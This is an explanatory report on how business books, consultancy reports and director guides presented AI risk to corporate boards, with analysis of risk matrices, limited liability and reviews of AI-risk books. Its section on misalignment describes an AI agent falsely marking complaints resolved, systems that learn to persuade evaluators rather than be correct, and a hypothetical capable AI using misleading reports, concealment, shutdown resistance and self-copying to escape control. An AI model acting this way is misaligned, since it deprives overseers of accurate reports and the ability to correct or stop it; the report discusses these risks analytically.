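# How business books, consultancies and director guides presented AI risk to corporate boards, 2015 to 2026

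## What boards oversee and what the warnings about advanced AI say

Since about 2015, company directors have learned about artificial intelligence mostly from business books, consultancies' reports for executives, and board guides written by law firms, accountants and directors' associations. Over the same period, some leading AI researchers have warned that advanced systems might escape human control, and that humanity might not survive if they did. Whether those warnings reached directors, and in what form, depends partly on what boards are responsible for and partly on what the researchers claimed.

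### The board and where its information comes from

A board of directors is the small group of people who hold final authority over a company. In Delaware, where most large American companies incorporate, section 141(a) of the *General Corporation Law* requires a company's affairs to be managed "by or under the direction of a board of directors". In a big company, the board appoints the chief executive, approves strategy and large transactions, and supervises, while the chief executive and other managers do nearly all the work of running the business. Shareholders neither supervise nor manage it, according to Open Casebook, an online law textbook, which adds that every American state has its own equivalent of the Delaware rule. The State of Delaware's *The Delaware Way* says directors owe their duties of loyalty and care to the corporation and its stockholders. Because the duties are owed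 to them, a harm to all of humanity fits awkwardly within a board's responsibilities.

Most directors do not work at the company they oversee. The chief executive is the only director who is not independent on 65% of boards in the S&P 500 index of large American companies, according to the *2025 US Board Index* (2025) from Spencer Stuart, a firm that recruits directors. New directors tend to be experienced business people. Spencer Stuart's *2026 S&P 500 New Director Snapshot* (2026) reports that 37% of them were current or former chief executives, more than half had retired, and their average age was about 60.

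Lipton, Cain and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Management and the Board of Directors*, a memorandum from the law firm Wachtell Lipton, write that boards "cannot and should not be involved in day-to-day risk management". They say directors should instead oversee it by satisfying themselves that managers have designed sensible policies, that the policies suit the company's strategy, and that people follow them. For example, a board would ask who tested the company's chatbot, what they found, and who will tell the board if it fails, rather than test the chatbot itself.

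Boards do much of this work in committees. Every S&P 500 board has an audit committee, which checks the accounts, a compensation committee and a nominating or governance committee. New York Stock Exchange rules also require the audit committee to discuss how the company assesses and manages risk, and on many boards it has the main responsibility for overseeing risk. Audit committees meet about eight times a year. Only 11% of S&P 500 boards had a separate risk committee in 2025, including 57% of those in finance, where the law requires large banks to have one, and 1% of those in information technology. Smaller companies have less committee time available. Nearly half of the Russell 3000, a much broader index, had three committees or fewer, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Board Practices and Composition in the Russell 3000 and S&P 500* (2025). Boards have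 mostly added AI to the work of existing committees. Nearly half of the boards of America's hundred largest companies had assigned it to a specific committee, often audit or governance, according to JD Supra's *Recent Developments for Directors* (2026).

Managers report to the board and its committees from a risk register, which is a list of scored risks, each with an owner and a set of controls. The next section explains how the scoring works and how extreme harms fare under it. Lipton and colleagues advise directors to review the categories of risk with management, including their likelihood, impact and countermeasures, and to compare them with the company's risk appetite, the amount and kind of risk that the board has decided to accept. They also want senior risk managers to feel free to raise urgent problems with the board outside the regular schedule.

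Outside lawyers, auditors and consultants also brief boards. Delaware law encourages directors to listen to them, because section 141(e) protects a director who relies in good faith on reports from the company's officers or from experts whom the company chose with reasonable care. Advisers also train directors. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026), advertising a session for June 2026, promised directors practical help with risk oversight, including "the growing challenge of information overload".

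Boards work part-time and have crowded agendas, so they mostly see what managers and advisers show them. A board will probably not learn the full extent of a danger if its managers and advisers have read nothing about it, or only about a smaller version of it, so what they read is worth studying.

### Misalignment and the argument to existential risk

Misalignment means that an AI system pursues goals that its developers or users did not intend. The simplest cause is a badly specified goal. Suppose an insurer wants satisfied customers and deploys an AI agent, a system that plans and takes actions through software tools with little human supervision. The insurer tells the agent to reduce the number of open complaints, and the agent marks complaints as resolved before anyone has dealt with them. The agent has not malfunctioned, and the board papers show fewer open complaints, but the customers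 are no better off.

Researchers have produced the same thing in experiments. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science that grew out of an intergovernmental summit, describes one in which people's feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing evaluators that they were correct, without making them correct more often. Wording the goal carefully does not remove the problem, because a system may also learn the wrong thing from its training. One team trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same spot. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

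Existential risk from AI is the possibility that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. The argument for it concerns misaligned systems that are also highly capable. The insurer's agent is only a nuisance because someone will eventually notice the problem and switch it off. A much more capable system could anticipate being shut down or retrained, either of which would prevent it from achieving almost any goal it might have. Misleading reports, concealment and resistance to shutdown would then help it achieve its goal, even if it were neither malicious nor conscious. If the system can also carry out long plans and copy itself to other computers, people may be unable to regain control without unacceptable losses.

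Bengio and colleagues name three conditions that would all have to hold for people to lose control of an AI system. The system must have capabilities that could undermine human control, and it must have a propensity to use them that way. People must also have deployed it somewhere that gives it the opportunity, which depends on how critical the surrounding systems are, what the AI can reach (the internet, cloud computing, other software) and what it has permission to do. Experts disagree widely about these conditions.

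In November 2026 Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI on human ratings who had recently joined the OpenAI Foundation's board, told an audience in Toronto that he saw a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, quotes his definition of a takeover: AI systems that pursue goals and "call the shots" on Earth as humans do today. Days later, speaking as a private citizen, Christiano put the risk over the next year nearer 10% than 1% (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). Yann LeCun, who shared computing's Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, is reportedly not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*).

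LeCun's reasons matter to directors because they point to ordinary management. He blames the year's incidents, in which AI agents broke into other organisations' systems, on poor oversight and badly built test environments, and says the agents did exactly what people had asked of them. He may well be right about those incidents, but this is a weaker answer to the worry about misalignment, because a system that does exactly what someone asked, with results nobody wanted, is the textbook case of it. Hinton's version of the worry, reported in *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026), is that intelligence and "wanting what we want" are separate things. According to the summary in *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano thinks that no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control.

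Other sceptics dispute the priorities more than the mechanism. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, accepts that AI is already doing harm and thinks that constant talk of the end of the world has made matters worse. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect capabilities to keep improving quickly but think that people and organisations will determine how fast society changes. They want a broad set of defences that includes alignment but centres on resilience, the ability to absorb shocks. On their view, boards that spent the decade hearing about security, reliability and staff training heard about roughly the right things.

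Neither side of this argument is new. In the early decades of computing, Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener raised the possibility that people could lose control of machines. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* brought the argument to a general readership. Governments met to discuss the dangers of frontier AI at Bletchley Park in November 2023, in Seoul in May 2024 and in Paris in February 2025. The first International AI Safety Report came out in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. The fullest sceptical case is Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. It compares AI to electricity and the internet.

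### Developers and deployers

Developers build AI models, and deployers use them in their own businesses. Frontier developers, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, build the most capable general-purpose models. Most companies with a board are deployers, as is a supermarket chain that buys a chatbot.

The difference affects how much an omission matters. Training, which the developer controls, largely shapes a model's capabilities and tendencies. A deployer mostly controls which systems the AI can reach and with what permissions. If the supermarket's directors never read about human extinction, they miss little that they could have acted on. They may still limit the chatbot's access to prevent fraud and protect privacy, and those limits also help with the larger concern.

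Unlike a supermarket's board, the directors of a frontier AI developer supervise the people who decide whether to train the next model, how thoroughly to test it, when to release it and how well to guard it against theft. They could vote on a proposal like the one Christiano made in November 2026, that developers stop improving their training algorithms until their security was good enough, which he thought might take six to 12 months. If these directors have learned to think of AI risk as bias, privacy and bad publicity, the company may have nobody above management asking about the dangers described in warnings about advanced AI.

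The distinction between developers and deployers is blurred, because developers also deploy their own models internally. Some deployers run power grids, payment systems or cloud computing, the critical settings where a failure of control would do the most damage. Bengio and colleagues note that competition may push deployers to spend less on safeguards or to grant wider permissions. The omission therefore matters more for an electricity company's board than for the supermarket's, though still less than for the board of the company that trained the model.

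### Three verdicts

To classify how a writer treats either concern, it is enough to ask whether the writer names it, keeps its meaning, and gives the board anything to do about it.

A concern is *absorbed* when the answer to every question is yes. It is *left out* when the writer never names it. It is *diluted* when the writer names it but recasts it as a smaller company risk, such as a technical fault or a threat to the brand. A writer also dilutes a concern by repeating the warning faithfully but giving directors nothing to do, since nothing then reaches the board's agenda. For the first question, the writer doesn't have to use the exact term. Consultancies often write "goal drift" for an AI agent that comes to optimise something other than the goal it was given, and that counts as naming misalignment.

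Here is an invented passage of the kind a director might read:

> AI agents can drift from their objectives. Boards should ask management for a quarterly report on agent error rates, so that drift does not erode customer trust.

The writer refers to misalignment as drift and gives the board a task. But drift here means a fault that shows up in an error rate, whereas the original worry is about a system that scores well on the measure while doing something else. The insurer's agent, for example, would have had a very low error rate. The passage therefore dilutes misalignment, and it leaves out existential risk. To absorb the warning about misalignment, the writer would have to say that the agent's own figures may mislead, and tell directors to ask who checks its work independently and who has the power to switch it off.

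The verdicts describe a text and do not mark it. A guide for supermarket directors that leaves out extinction may be an excellent guide.

### Who writes for boards, and who pays

| Kind of text | Who writes it | Who pays | Who reads it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business books | Academics, consultants, executives, journalists | Publishers and book buyers | Managers, general readers, some directors |
| Consultancy reports | Consultants and their research staff | The consultancy, which sells advice on the same subject | Executives, who brief boards |
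| Guides for directors | Directors' associations, law firms, accounting firms | Members, sponsors or the firm itself | Directors and company secretaries |
| Surveys of directors and chief executives | Trade publications, consultancies, search firms | The publisher or a sponsor, often one that sells to boards | Directors, executives, journalists |
| Risk disclosures in company filings | Company lawyers and finance staff | The company, because securities law requires disclosure | Investors and regulators |
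| Legal analysis | Law firms and law professors | Firms and universities | Company lawyers and directors |

Readers can use charters, public statements and press reports to check whether the boards of frontier AI developers acted on any of this.

The third column matters because much of this reading is free to directors, and someone else has a reason to pay for it. Corporate Board Member's *How Boards Are Rethinking Risk, Data And AI* draws on a 2026 survey of more than 200 public company directors that the magazine ran with Diligent Institute, the research arm of a company that sells software to boards. Wachtell Lipton, which advises boards for fees, circulates its memorandum to the same kind of reader. Commercial sponsorship favours risks for which the sponsor has something to sell, and few firms have had a service to offer against the loss of human control. The contents can still be accurate,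 and a firm that wants clients has good reason to make them so.

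## Why standard risk management tends to drop extreme harms

Directors usually hear researchers' warnings about AI second-hand, from a risk manager, a consultant or a lawyer. Scholars of risk, law and management have explained how such people change what they pass on, though most of these scholars were not writing about AI. They propose different causes, so the books, reports and filings of the past decade can support some of their explanations and count against others.

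### From a list of worries to a board paper

Enterprise risk management is the standard corporate method of listing, scoring, assigning and monitoring all of a company's risks together. COSO, a group of American accounting and auditing associations whose framework many companies follow, links it to "the achievement of the entity's objectives" (quoted in Arena et al., 2010). Arena et al. add that the method can differ between organisations, and even within one organisation over time. The version described below is simple and common.

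Suppose a company worth $10 billion develops AI models. Its managers first identify risks by listing events that could stop the company from meeting its objectives. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) gives the standard definition of risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, and here the objectives are the company's. A harm to strangers might therefore be listed only if it would lead to a lawsuit, a fine or lost customers.

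The managers then score each risk's likelihood and impact from 1 to 5. At this company, a likelihood of 1 means a chance below 2% a year, 2 means 2% to 15%, and 4 means 30% to 60%. An impact of 3 means a loss of $20 million to $100 million, and 5 means more than $500 million. The managers multiply the two scores, rank the risks by the result, and give each one an owner. The chief risk officer reports every risk that scores 8 or more to the board.

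| Risk | Likelihood | Impact | Score | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data breach | 4 | 3 | 12 | Head of security |
| Very large regulatory fine | 2 | 5 | 10 | General counsel |
| Loss of key engineers | 3 | 3 | 9 | Head of personnel |
| AI catastrophe that harms humanity | 1 | 5 | 5 | Unclear |

The directors read about the breach, the fine and the engineers, but not about the catastrophe. The catastrophe also has no obvious owner, because the natural candidate, the head of research, runs the project that creates the danger.

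### What the scoring does to rare disasters

Suppose the data breach has a 40% chance of happening this year and would cost $25 million. Its expected loss, the probability multiplied by the cost, is $10 million. If the catastrophe has a 0.1% chance and would do $10 trillion of harm, its expected loss is $10 billion, a thousand times that of the breach, although its score is less than half as high.

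The top impact band has no ceiling, so a $600 million fine and a $10 trillion disaster both score 5. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, Cox (2008) calls this range compression. A risk matrix is the same scoring system drawn as a grid, usually with green, yellow and red cells. Cox found that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, for example less than 10%.

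The multiplication is also unsound. Scores from 1 to 5 only rank risks, so a risk scored 4 for severity isn't necessarily twice as severe as one scored 2. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, points out that nobody would multiply the words "high" and "moderate", but people readily do so once the words have numbers attached. Safety specialists make the same mistake. Wolters Kluwer, an information company, criticises guidance from Britain's Civil Aviation Authority in which the numbers imply that one kind of event is exactly twice as risky as another.

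Changing the scale or the forecast may not be enough to rank the catastrophe above the breach. One of the alternative scales that Krisper lists doubles at each step, so that the five ranks become 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16. On that scale the breach scores 8 × 4 = 32 and the catastrophe 1 × 16 = 16. Even a much more pessimistic forecast, a 10% chance of catastrophe within the year, would raise the likelihood only to 2 and the score on the original scale to 10, still below the breach. Krisper also reports that people tend to avoid the ends of a scale, so some managers might give the catastrophe a 4 for impact instead of a 5, which would lower its score further.

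Cox proved that even a carefully designed risk matrix has a similar problem. Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009), a post on a management blog, explains the proof. Cox sets three conditions. Every risk in a red cell should be larger than every risk in a green one. A small increase in likelihood and impact should not move a risk straight from green to red. And, as far as possible for the red and green cells, risks of equal size should have the same colour. He shows that a matrix can meet these conditions only if every cell in the lowest-likelihood row is green, whatever the impact.

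A small calculation shows why no cell in the lowest-likelihood row can be red. If likelihood and impact are each measured from 0 to 1 and divided into five equal bands, the cell for the lowest likelihood and highest impact includes a risk with a likelihood of 0.01 and an impact of 0.9, which multiply to 0.009. The green cell for the lowest likelihood and lowest impact includes a risk of 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.0225. Making the first cell red would therefore rank the smaller risk above the larger one. The lowest likelihood band causes this problem because it extends down to zero and so includes both unlikely and almost impossible events.

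Matrices can also overrate the rarer, larger event. Krisper repeats Cox's example of two fuel leaks rated under an American military standard. One leak spills an ounce five times an hour, and the other spills ten pounds once a week. The standard would rate the weekly spill higher, although the frequent leak loses 52.5 pounds a week. The tendency to underrate catastrophes comes more specifically from a top impact band with no upper limit and a bottom likelihood band with no lower limit. According to Cox, matrices perform worst when frequent risks are mild and rare ones are severe. They can then be "worse than useless", because ranking the risks at random would do better. A list of AI risks that runs from chatbot errors to human extinction has this pattern.

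Practitioners have a fair defence of risk matrices. Julian Talbot (2018), a risk consultant, says the discussion that a matrix prompts is sometimes more useful than the rating. Even Cox recommends using matrices cautiously rather than banning them. A company can also add a rule that any risk with an impact of 5 goes to the board, whatever its overall score. The people who run these systems have some freedom to make such changes. Mikes, who studied risk experts at work, found that they sometimes expand their responsibilities and sometimes limit them.

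Risk managers also get little help from research when scoring extreme AI harms. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) reports that most analysis of catastrophic AI risk is still qualitative, which makes it hard to use for setting priorities or thresholds. Methods for quantifying such risks exist, including the one in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025), but a risk manager filling in a register in 2018 or 2023 had little to copy from. Companies usually correct their registers after something goes wrong, but *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) observes that humanity could not learn from an existential catastrophe and do better next time.

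If scoring removes extreme harms, texts that rank AI risks by likelihood and impact should put privacy, security and bias near the top and loss of control near the bottom or nowhere. Texts without scoring should include extreme harms more often. Business books are a useful check because they don't require a risk register. If they leave out extreme harms as often as risk guides do, scoring can't be the main cause.

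### Losses larger than the company

Even if the invented company replaced its matrix with an exact calculation of expected losses, the catastrophe might still not reach the top of the list. Under limited liability, shareholders can lose their investment but do not have to pay the company's remaining debts. For them, a disaster that costs $10 trillion is no worse financially than one that costs $10 billion, because either wipes out a company worth $10 billion.

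Suppose a company is considering a project with a 99.9% chance of gaining $1 billion and a 0.1% chance of doing $10 trillion of harm.

| | For the company | For society |
|---|---|---|
| Expected gain | $999 million | $999 million |
| Expected loss | $10 million | $10 billion |
| Balance | Gain of $989 million | Loss of about $9 billion |
| Highest chance of disaster at which the project is worthwhile | About 9% | About 0.01% |

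A board that considered only the company's money would easily approve the project, and would still approve it if the chance of disaster were 50 times higher. The figures for society leave out any benefit to customers, so a project with very large public benefits could be worth the risk. The company's expected loss from a disaster is $10 million, the same as its expected loss from the data breach, so an accurate accountant would tell the directors that the two risks are equally serious for the company.

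*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) worked out the general case. Its simplest example is a person with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of damage and who treats the accident as costing $30,000. Shavell applies the same reasoning to an electricity company with $100 million in assets that is deciding whether to build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in losses. The company may build a plant that it should not, and may then spend too little on safety.

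Let *x* be the amount spent on precautions, *p(x)* the probability of an accident after taking them, and *L* the harm. Society does best when *x + p(x)L* is as small as possible, but a risk-neutral injurer with assets of only *y* will minimise *x + p(x)y*. For the AI company, *L* is a thousand times *y*. A safety measure that halved the chance of disaster, from 0.1% to 0.05%, would be worth up to $5 billion to society but only $5 million to the company.

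Under strict liability, an injurer pays for any harm it causes, while under a negligence rule it pays only if it took too little care. Shavell shows that the negligence rule gives injurers a stronger reason to be careful than strict liability does, even some who could not pay for all the harm, because they can avoid liability altogether by meeting the required standard. But to avoid an expected liability of $10 million, the AI company would spend only up to about $10 million on meeting the standard. If the standard cost $100 million, the company would risk the liability instead.

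Later economists have qualified the result. Dari Mattiacci (2003) argues that the effect on safety depends largely on what kind of precaution is available. Friehe (2007), in *A note on judgment proofness and risk aversion*, shows that people who dislike risk and cannot pay in full may take more care than some who can. Directors may well dislike risk, since their jobs and reputations depend on a single company. Limited liability also would not protect them or their families from human extinction. This gives directors a personal reason to care about that risk, although each would bear only a tiny share of the total harm.

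If this explanation is right, writers who advise boards on behalf of shareholders should describe AI harms by their cost to the company: fines, lawsuits and falls in the share price. A guide that told directors to reject a profitable project because it might do more damage than the company could pay for would be evidence against it. But the explanation covers only companies that could cause that much damage. A supermarket's chatbot is unlikely to bankrupt the supermarket, so if guides for supermarkets leave out extreme harms, the cap on shareholders' losses is probably not the reason.

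### How managers and their advisers reshape ideas

Management scholars would expect a warning to change even if nobody scored it or put a price on it. Barbara Czarniawska and Bernward Joerges called this process translation in "Travels of Ideas", a chapter of Czarniawska and Sevón's *Translating Organizational Change* (1996). Corvellec and Eriksson-Zetterquist (2017), summarising the theory in *Barbara Czarniawska*, write that organisations imitate one another, but each adapts a fashionable idea to its own understanding, traditions, needs and means. This always changes the idea, though not necessarily for the worse.

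A consultant who wants bankers to understand misalignment might describe it as drift, the statisticians' term for a model becoming less accurate as conditions change. Banks already employ people to check their lending models for drift as customers change. The bankers will understand the word immediately, but they will think of a gradual loss of accuracy, not the pursuit of a wrong goal. The word also has a practical benefit for them, because the bank already has staff, a budget and a reporting line for drift.

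A theory that ideas always change would fit almost any change in a warning, so it needs a stricter test. If the theory is right, the changes should follow the readers' existing habits. Guides for banks should present AI risk as a matter of model checking, and guides by lawyers should present it as a matter of liability. It would count against the theory if writers for banks, retailers and hospitals all described misalignment as researchers do. Some of the original meaning should survive too, since *The Translation of Management Knowledge*, a review of this research, holds that knowledge "both changes and retains" its characteristics. If a guide omits a danger completely, that is harder to explain as translation.

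Management fashion may help explain the silence about extreme harms. In *Management Fashion*, Abrahamson (1996) defines such a fashion as a temporary shared belief that a technique is at the forefront of management progress. Consulting firms, management gurus, business media and business schools compete to supply these techniques. They create or find many, select the ones they think managers will want, build a case for them and spread it. His main example is the quality circle, a meeting in which workers discuss how to improve a product. Nearly a third of American organisations with more than 500 employees reported adopting quality circles between 1980 and 1982. By 1987, more than 80% of the Fortune 500 companies that had adopted them in the 1980s had dropped them.

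This account describes the spread of techniques that managers can adopt and be seen to adopt. Responsible AI, the business term for programmes that cover fairness, transparency, privacy, security and accountability, easily fits that description. A retailer has no comparable technique to adopt for the possibility that humanity permanently loses control of its future, so fashion setters would have little reason to select that risk.

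The fashion theory also predicts that writers would lose interest in AI risk after a few years, though at different times. Abrahamson and Fairchild (1999), in *Management fashion*, found that different groups began and stopped promoting quality circles at different times. Steady coverage over many years would count against the theory, as would prominent warnings with no technique attached. A sudden rise in coverage would not prove it, because Abrahamson insists that managers also look for new techniques when technology or the economy gives them real problems. A loss of interest while AI incidents were still increasing would be better evidence. Czarniawska and Panozzo remark that fashion is rarely treated neutrally, but a fashionable idea may be a good one.

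Michael Power's *The Risk Management of Everything* (2004) is more concerned with blame. Power separates primary risk, such as the risk that a company's accounts are wrong, from secondary risk, such as the risk that the auditor gets sued or loses its reputation over them. He argues that professionals, companies and governments increasingly spend their effort on secondary risk. They turn a difficult danger into a problem of organisational control, with procedures and records that someone can audit. After the British doctor Harold Shipman murdered his patients, for example, the authorities turned to systems for registering and monitoring doctors.

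Power accepts that societies have to organise against danger somehow, but he argues that people who worry about showing they followed the system attend less to the danger itself. In *The risk management of nothing* (Power, 2009), written after the financial crisis, he extends this criticism to enterprise risk management. He says it had followed the "logic of the audit trail" and failed to deal with how risks connect across organisations, so the security it offered was limited at best and illusory at worst.

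If Power is right, we would expect AI guidance for boards to contain many policies, inventories, committees and minutes, but little about whether any of them would stop a system that was behaving badly. Directors would learn how to show that the board had asked about AI. Guidance that recommended tests a project could fail, and the power to stop it if it did, would be evidence against him. Power also recommends scenario analysis as a way to imagine alternatives to the present rather than to predict the future. This would suit extreme AI risks rather well. A guide that had directors work through a loss of control without estimating its probability would follow his advice.

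### What advisers have to sell

Firms that advise boards often sell help with both adopting AI and managing its risks. A consultancy might, for example, hope to sell a client a $5 million project to install AI agents and a $1 million programme to control them. If it tells the client that the agents are perfectly safe, it may sell only the first. If it says that they carry serious but manageable risks, it may sell both. If it says that nobody knows how to keep much more capable systems under control, the client may decide to wait and buy neither. The consultancy would earn the most by calling the risks serious but manageable, and its staff could say so sincerely. It may also be true, particularly for the agents on sale.

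*Management fashions and fads*, a conceptual paper, considers a harsher version of this argument, that gurus and consultants might be "evil Svengalis" who spread contagious ideas that serve only themselves. An obvious objection is that advisers also gain from alarm. If frightened clients spend more, advisers should be eager to warn them about extreme harms. Abrahamson describes how promoters of new techniques frighten managers with the prospect of failure before offering the remedy. Power gives the example of job references, which became so cautious and uninformative that employers began hiring consultants to investigate applicants.

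The objection and the original argument are compatible if advisers profit from raising alarm only about dangers they can sell a remedy for. We would then expect them to write forcefully about cyberattacks, regulation and competitors who adopt AI faster, and to say little about losing control of superintelligence. Their coverage should also change with their products. Once firms can sell tests and monitoring for AI agents, they should write much more about misalignment but still rarely mention extinction. An adviser that gave prominence to a danger it had no service for, or ignored one it could have charged for, would be evidence against the argument.

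A direct test would compare what firms earn from AI adoption with what they earn from AI risk work, and check whether their warnings reflect those earnings. Without such figures, the argument remains a plausible theory about motives. A more innocent explanation is that people write about what they know, so a consultant who has spent 20 years on data security will write about data security regardless of what it earns.

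### The case for leaving extreme harms off the agenda

It is doubtful that anything has gone wrong at most boards when a warning about extreme harm fails to reach them, though these explanations can make it sound that way. An audit committee has to choose what to discuss. At a supermarket, an hour spent on the data breach may lead to better passwords, a tested backup and a smaller loss, while an hour spent on human extinction will probably change nothing. The low score for extinction in the supermarket's risk register is therefore reasonable, even though the arithmetic behind it is bad, because the directors need to know how much risk their own company adds and how much it could remove, and both amounts are close to zero.

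This defence is much weaker for the hypothetical AI company, because its directors can stop the project. If they use the method that suits the supermarket, they will overlook one of the few extreme risks that a board could reduce.

A different defence is that protecting the whole public from danger is the state's job. Shavell's work gives this good support. The threat of a lawsuit will not make a company careful enough if it cannot pay for the harm it might do, and he lists direct safety regulation among the remedies. Compulsory insurance is another, but no insurer could pay out $10 trillion. Insurance can even make a company less careful if the insurer cannot see how much care it takes, because the company then has less to lose. Economists are still working out how to design penalties for firms whose members cannot pay them, for example in *Optimal Structure of Penalties with Judgment-Proof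 Injurers* (Pommey, 2026).

Shavell also explains that regulation works only as well as the regulator's ability to write suitable rules. A company that obeys the rules still does not pay for the harm it may cause, so it has too much reason to go ahead with a dangerous project. He thinks a combination of imperfect remedies would probably be best. Power adds that government agencies have adopted risk management from business and also worry about their own reputations, so officials may filter out the same dangers that managers do. Regulators also depend on companies for much of what they know about a new model, so directors who leave extreme harms to the state still have to make sure that their managers look for those harms and report what they find.

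## Business books from 2014 to 2026

Business books do not have to rate risks as a risk register does, so they can give 300 pages or a single line to a danger that a risk manager would score at 5 out of 25. Of the ten books compared here, four were written to warn readers about where AI is heading, and six mainly advise people who want to use it.

### Four books that warned

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) is best known for its example of a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips. Bostrom, then a philosopher at Oxford, argues that a capable enough paperclip maker would use up everything within its reach, including people, because almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources. The book is difficult to read, but it reached business readers. Elon Musk recommended it on Twitter in August 2014, and Bill Gates recommended it the following year.

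Most of the advice in Bostrom's book is for engineers and governments, but the board of an AI developer could have used two of his ideas. One is a tripwire, a set of tests that shuts a system down if it shows signs of dangerous behaviour. The other is a "windfall clause", a company's promise that if its annual profits pass a very high threshold, such as a trillion dollars, the excess will go to all of humanity. Bostrom thinks developers in a race will neglect safety, and that a commitment to share the windfall makes cooperation easier. Making the promise costs a company almost nothing, because hardly any company expects to earn that much. The book has nothing comparable for boards of companies that only use AI.

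Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto's business school, found Bostrom's argument familiar. His *Of Homo Economicus and Superintelligence* calls Bostrom's work "at its most basic a book about regulation" and puts its warning in economic terms without playing it down. Gans notes that a dangerous AI kept in a sealed box would still have a weak link, because someone always has a key, and a patient enough AI will find it.

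Russell (2019), co-author of a leading AI textbook, wrote *Human Compatible* for general readers. He criticizes what he calls the standard model, in which people give a machine a fixed objective and the machine pursues it. He says this works only if the objective is complete and correct, or if people can easily reset the machine. He would rather build machines that are uncertain about what people want and learn it from their choices. Such machines would ask permission, accept correction and let people switch them off.

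Russell also makes a commercial case. He imagines a household robot looking after hungry children when the refrigerator is empty. The robot accounts for the cat's nutritional value but not its sentimental value, so it cooks the cat, and within hours the whole domestic-robot industry is out of business. Russell expects companies to form safety consortia and enforce common standards because one careless company could ruin the others. Two pages later he is less hopeful, writing that the first company to succeed in self-driving cars would gain a large and growing advantage, and that the race had made careful engineering look less important than "snazzy demos, talent grabs, and premature rollouts".

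The second passage is more convincing. The market can punish the maker of a robot that cooks a cat, because the failure is visible and people survive it, but it can't punish the maker of a system that behaves well until nobody can stop it. Russell ultimately hopes for mathematical proofs of safety, and eventually regulation, rather than relying on the market.

McKinsey later published a conversation with Russell, so some executives will have met his ideas in shorter form. But on page 251 of his 2019 book about losing control of AI, he concedes that there were "no implementable recommendations" for organisations concerned about keeping control of it. A rule that AI must be "safe and controllable" would carry no weight, he explains, because the words had no precise meaning and engineers had no established method for meeting it. It is hard to blame management writers for offering boards nothing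 to adopt when Russell had nothing to offer them either.

*The Coming Wave* (2023), by Mustafa Suleyman and Michael Bhaskar, is about containment, meaning society's ability to keep control of powerful technologies as they become cheap and spread. Suleyman co-founded the AI company DeepMind and now runs Microsoft's AI division. He has little patience with debates about when superintelligence will arrive. He worries more about what people will do with very capable systems, such as designing a pathogen or attacking a country's computer networks, and about governments too weak to respond.

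Suleyman and Bhaskar ask more of companies than Bostrom or Russell does. They suggest a law requiring frontier developers to spend at least 20% of their research budgets on safety, and they want outside audits of AI systems. They also discuss how to build a purpose other than profit into a company's legal structure. Suleyman describes years of failed negotiations over turning DeepMind, which Google had bought, into a "global interest company" with independent trustees. Directors of an AI company would find this one of the more useful parts of the book, since it shows how hard such a change is once an owner has billions of dollars at stake.

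In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published in September 2025, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that AI systems end up with preferences nobody chose, because developers train them rather than design them piece by piece. They say a superhuman system acting on those preferences would kill everyone, leaving no second attempt. They propose a worldwide halt under a treaty strict enough that nobody could own more than eight of the best AI chips of 2024 without monitoring. They think one company stopping alone would change little because its rivals would continue, but they still clearly want a developer's board to stop and support the treaty.

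The book became a *New York Times* bestseller, and *The New Yorker* and *The Guardian* named it among the best of the year. Ahuja (2025), in *Confronting AI, nature's sentience and our own end*, called its case "chillingly plausible". Her review ran under the science heading, next to a history of extinction. Directors could easily have come across the argument in a newspaper, but might have missed it if they read only the business pages.

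### AI as cheap prediction

In *Prediction Machines* (2018), Gans and two colleagues at Toronto, Ajay Agrawal and Avi Goldfarb, gave managers a much calmer way to think about AI. They treat its rise as a fall in the cost of prediction, a term they use for more than forecasting. Elsewhere, they describe machine learning as a tool that uses information people have to fill in information they lack. For example, a bank's software predicts whether a payment is fraudulent, and a translation program predicts what a human translator would write.

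When prediction becomes cheap, people use more of it, including for tasks they had never thought of as prediction. As with anything that gets cheaper, whatever people use alongside it becomes more valuable and whatever it replaces becomes less so. The value of data therefore rises, as does that of human judgement, in the book's sense of deciding how much each possible outcome matters. The work of people who make predictions for a living loses value.

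Suppose a bank loses $200 when it lets a fraudulent payment through, and $5 in staff time and goodwill when it blocks a genuine one. If the machine estimates the probability of fraud as *p*, the bank should block the payment when 200*p* is greater than 5(1 − *p*), or when *p* is above about 2.4%. The bank's managers supply the two dollar figures.

A manager who sees AI this way will quickly notice some risks. The machine may get *p* wrong, or get it wrong more often for some groups of customers than for others. A criminal may work out how to keep *p* low. The eighteenth chapter, *Managing AI Risk*, covers problems of this kind. It opens with Harvard professor Latanya Sweeney's finding that searches for names associated with Black Americans produced advertisements suggesting an arrest record. It then lists five further risks: confident errors where data are scarce, false input from hackers,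 many companies failing together because they use the same system, theft of a model by querying it, and manipulated feedback that teaches a system destructive behaviour. The list is good, and a company could have acted on all of it in 2018.

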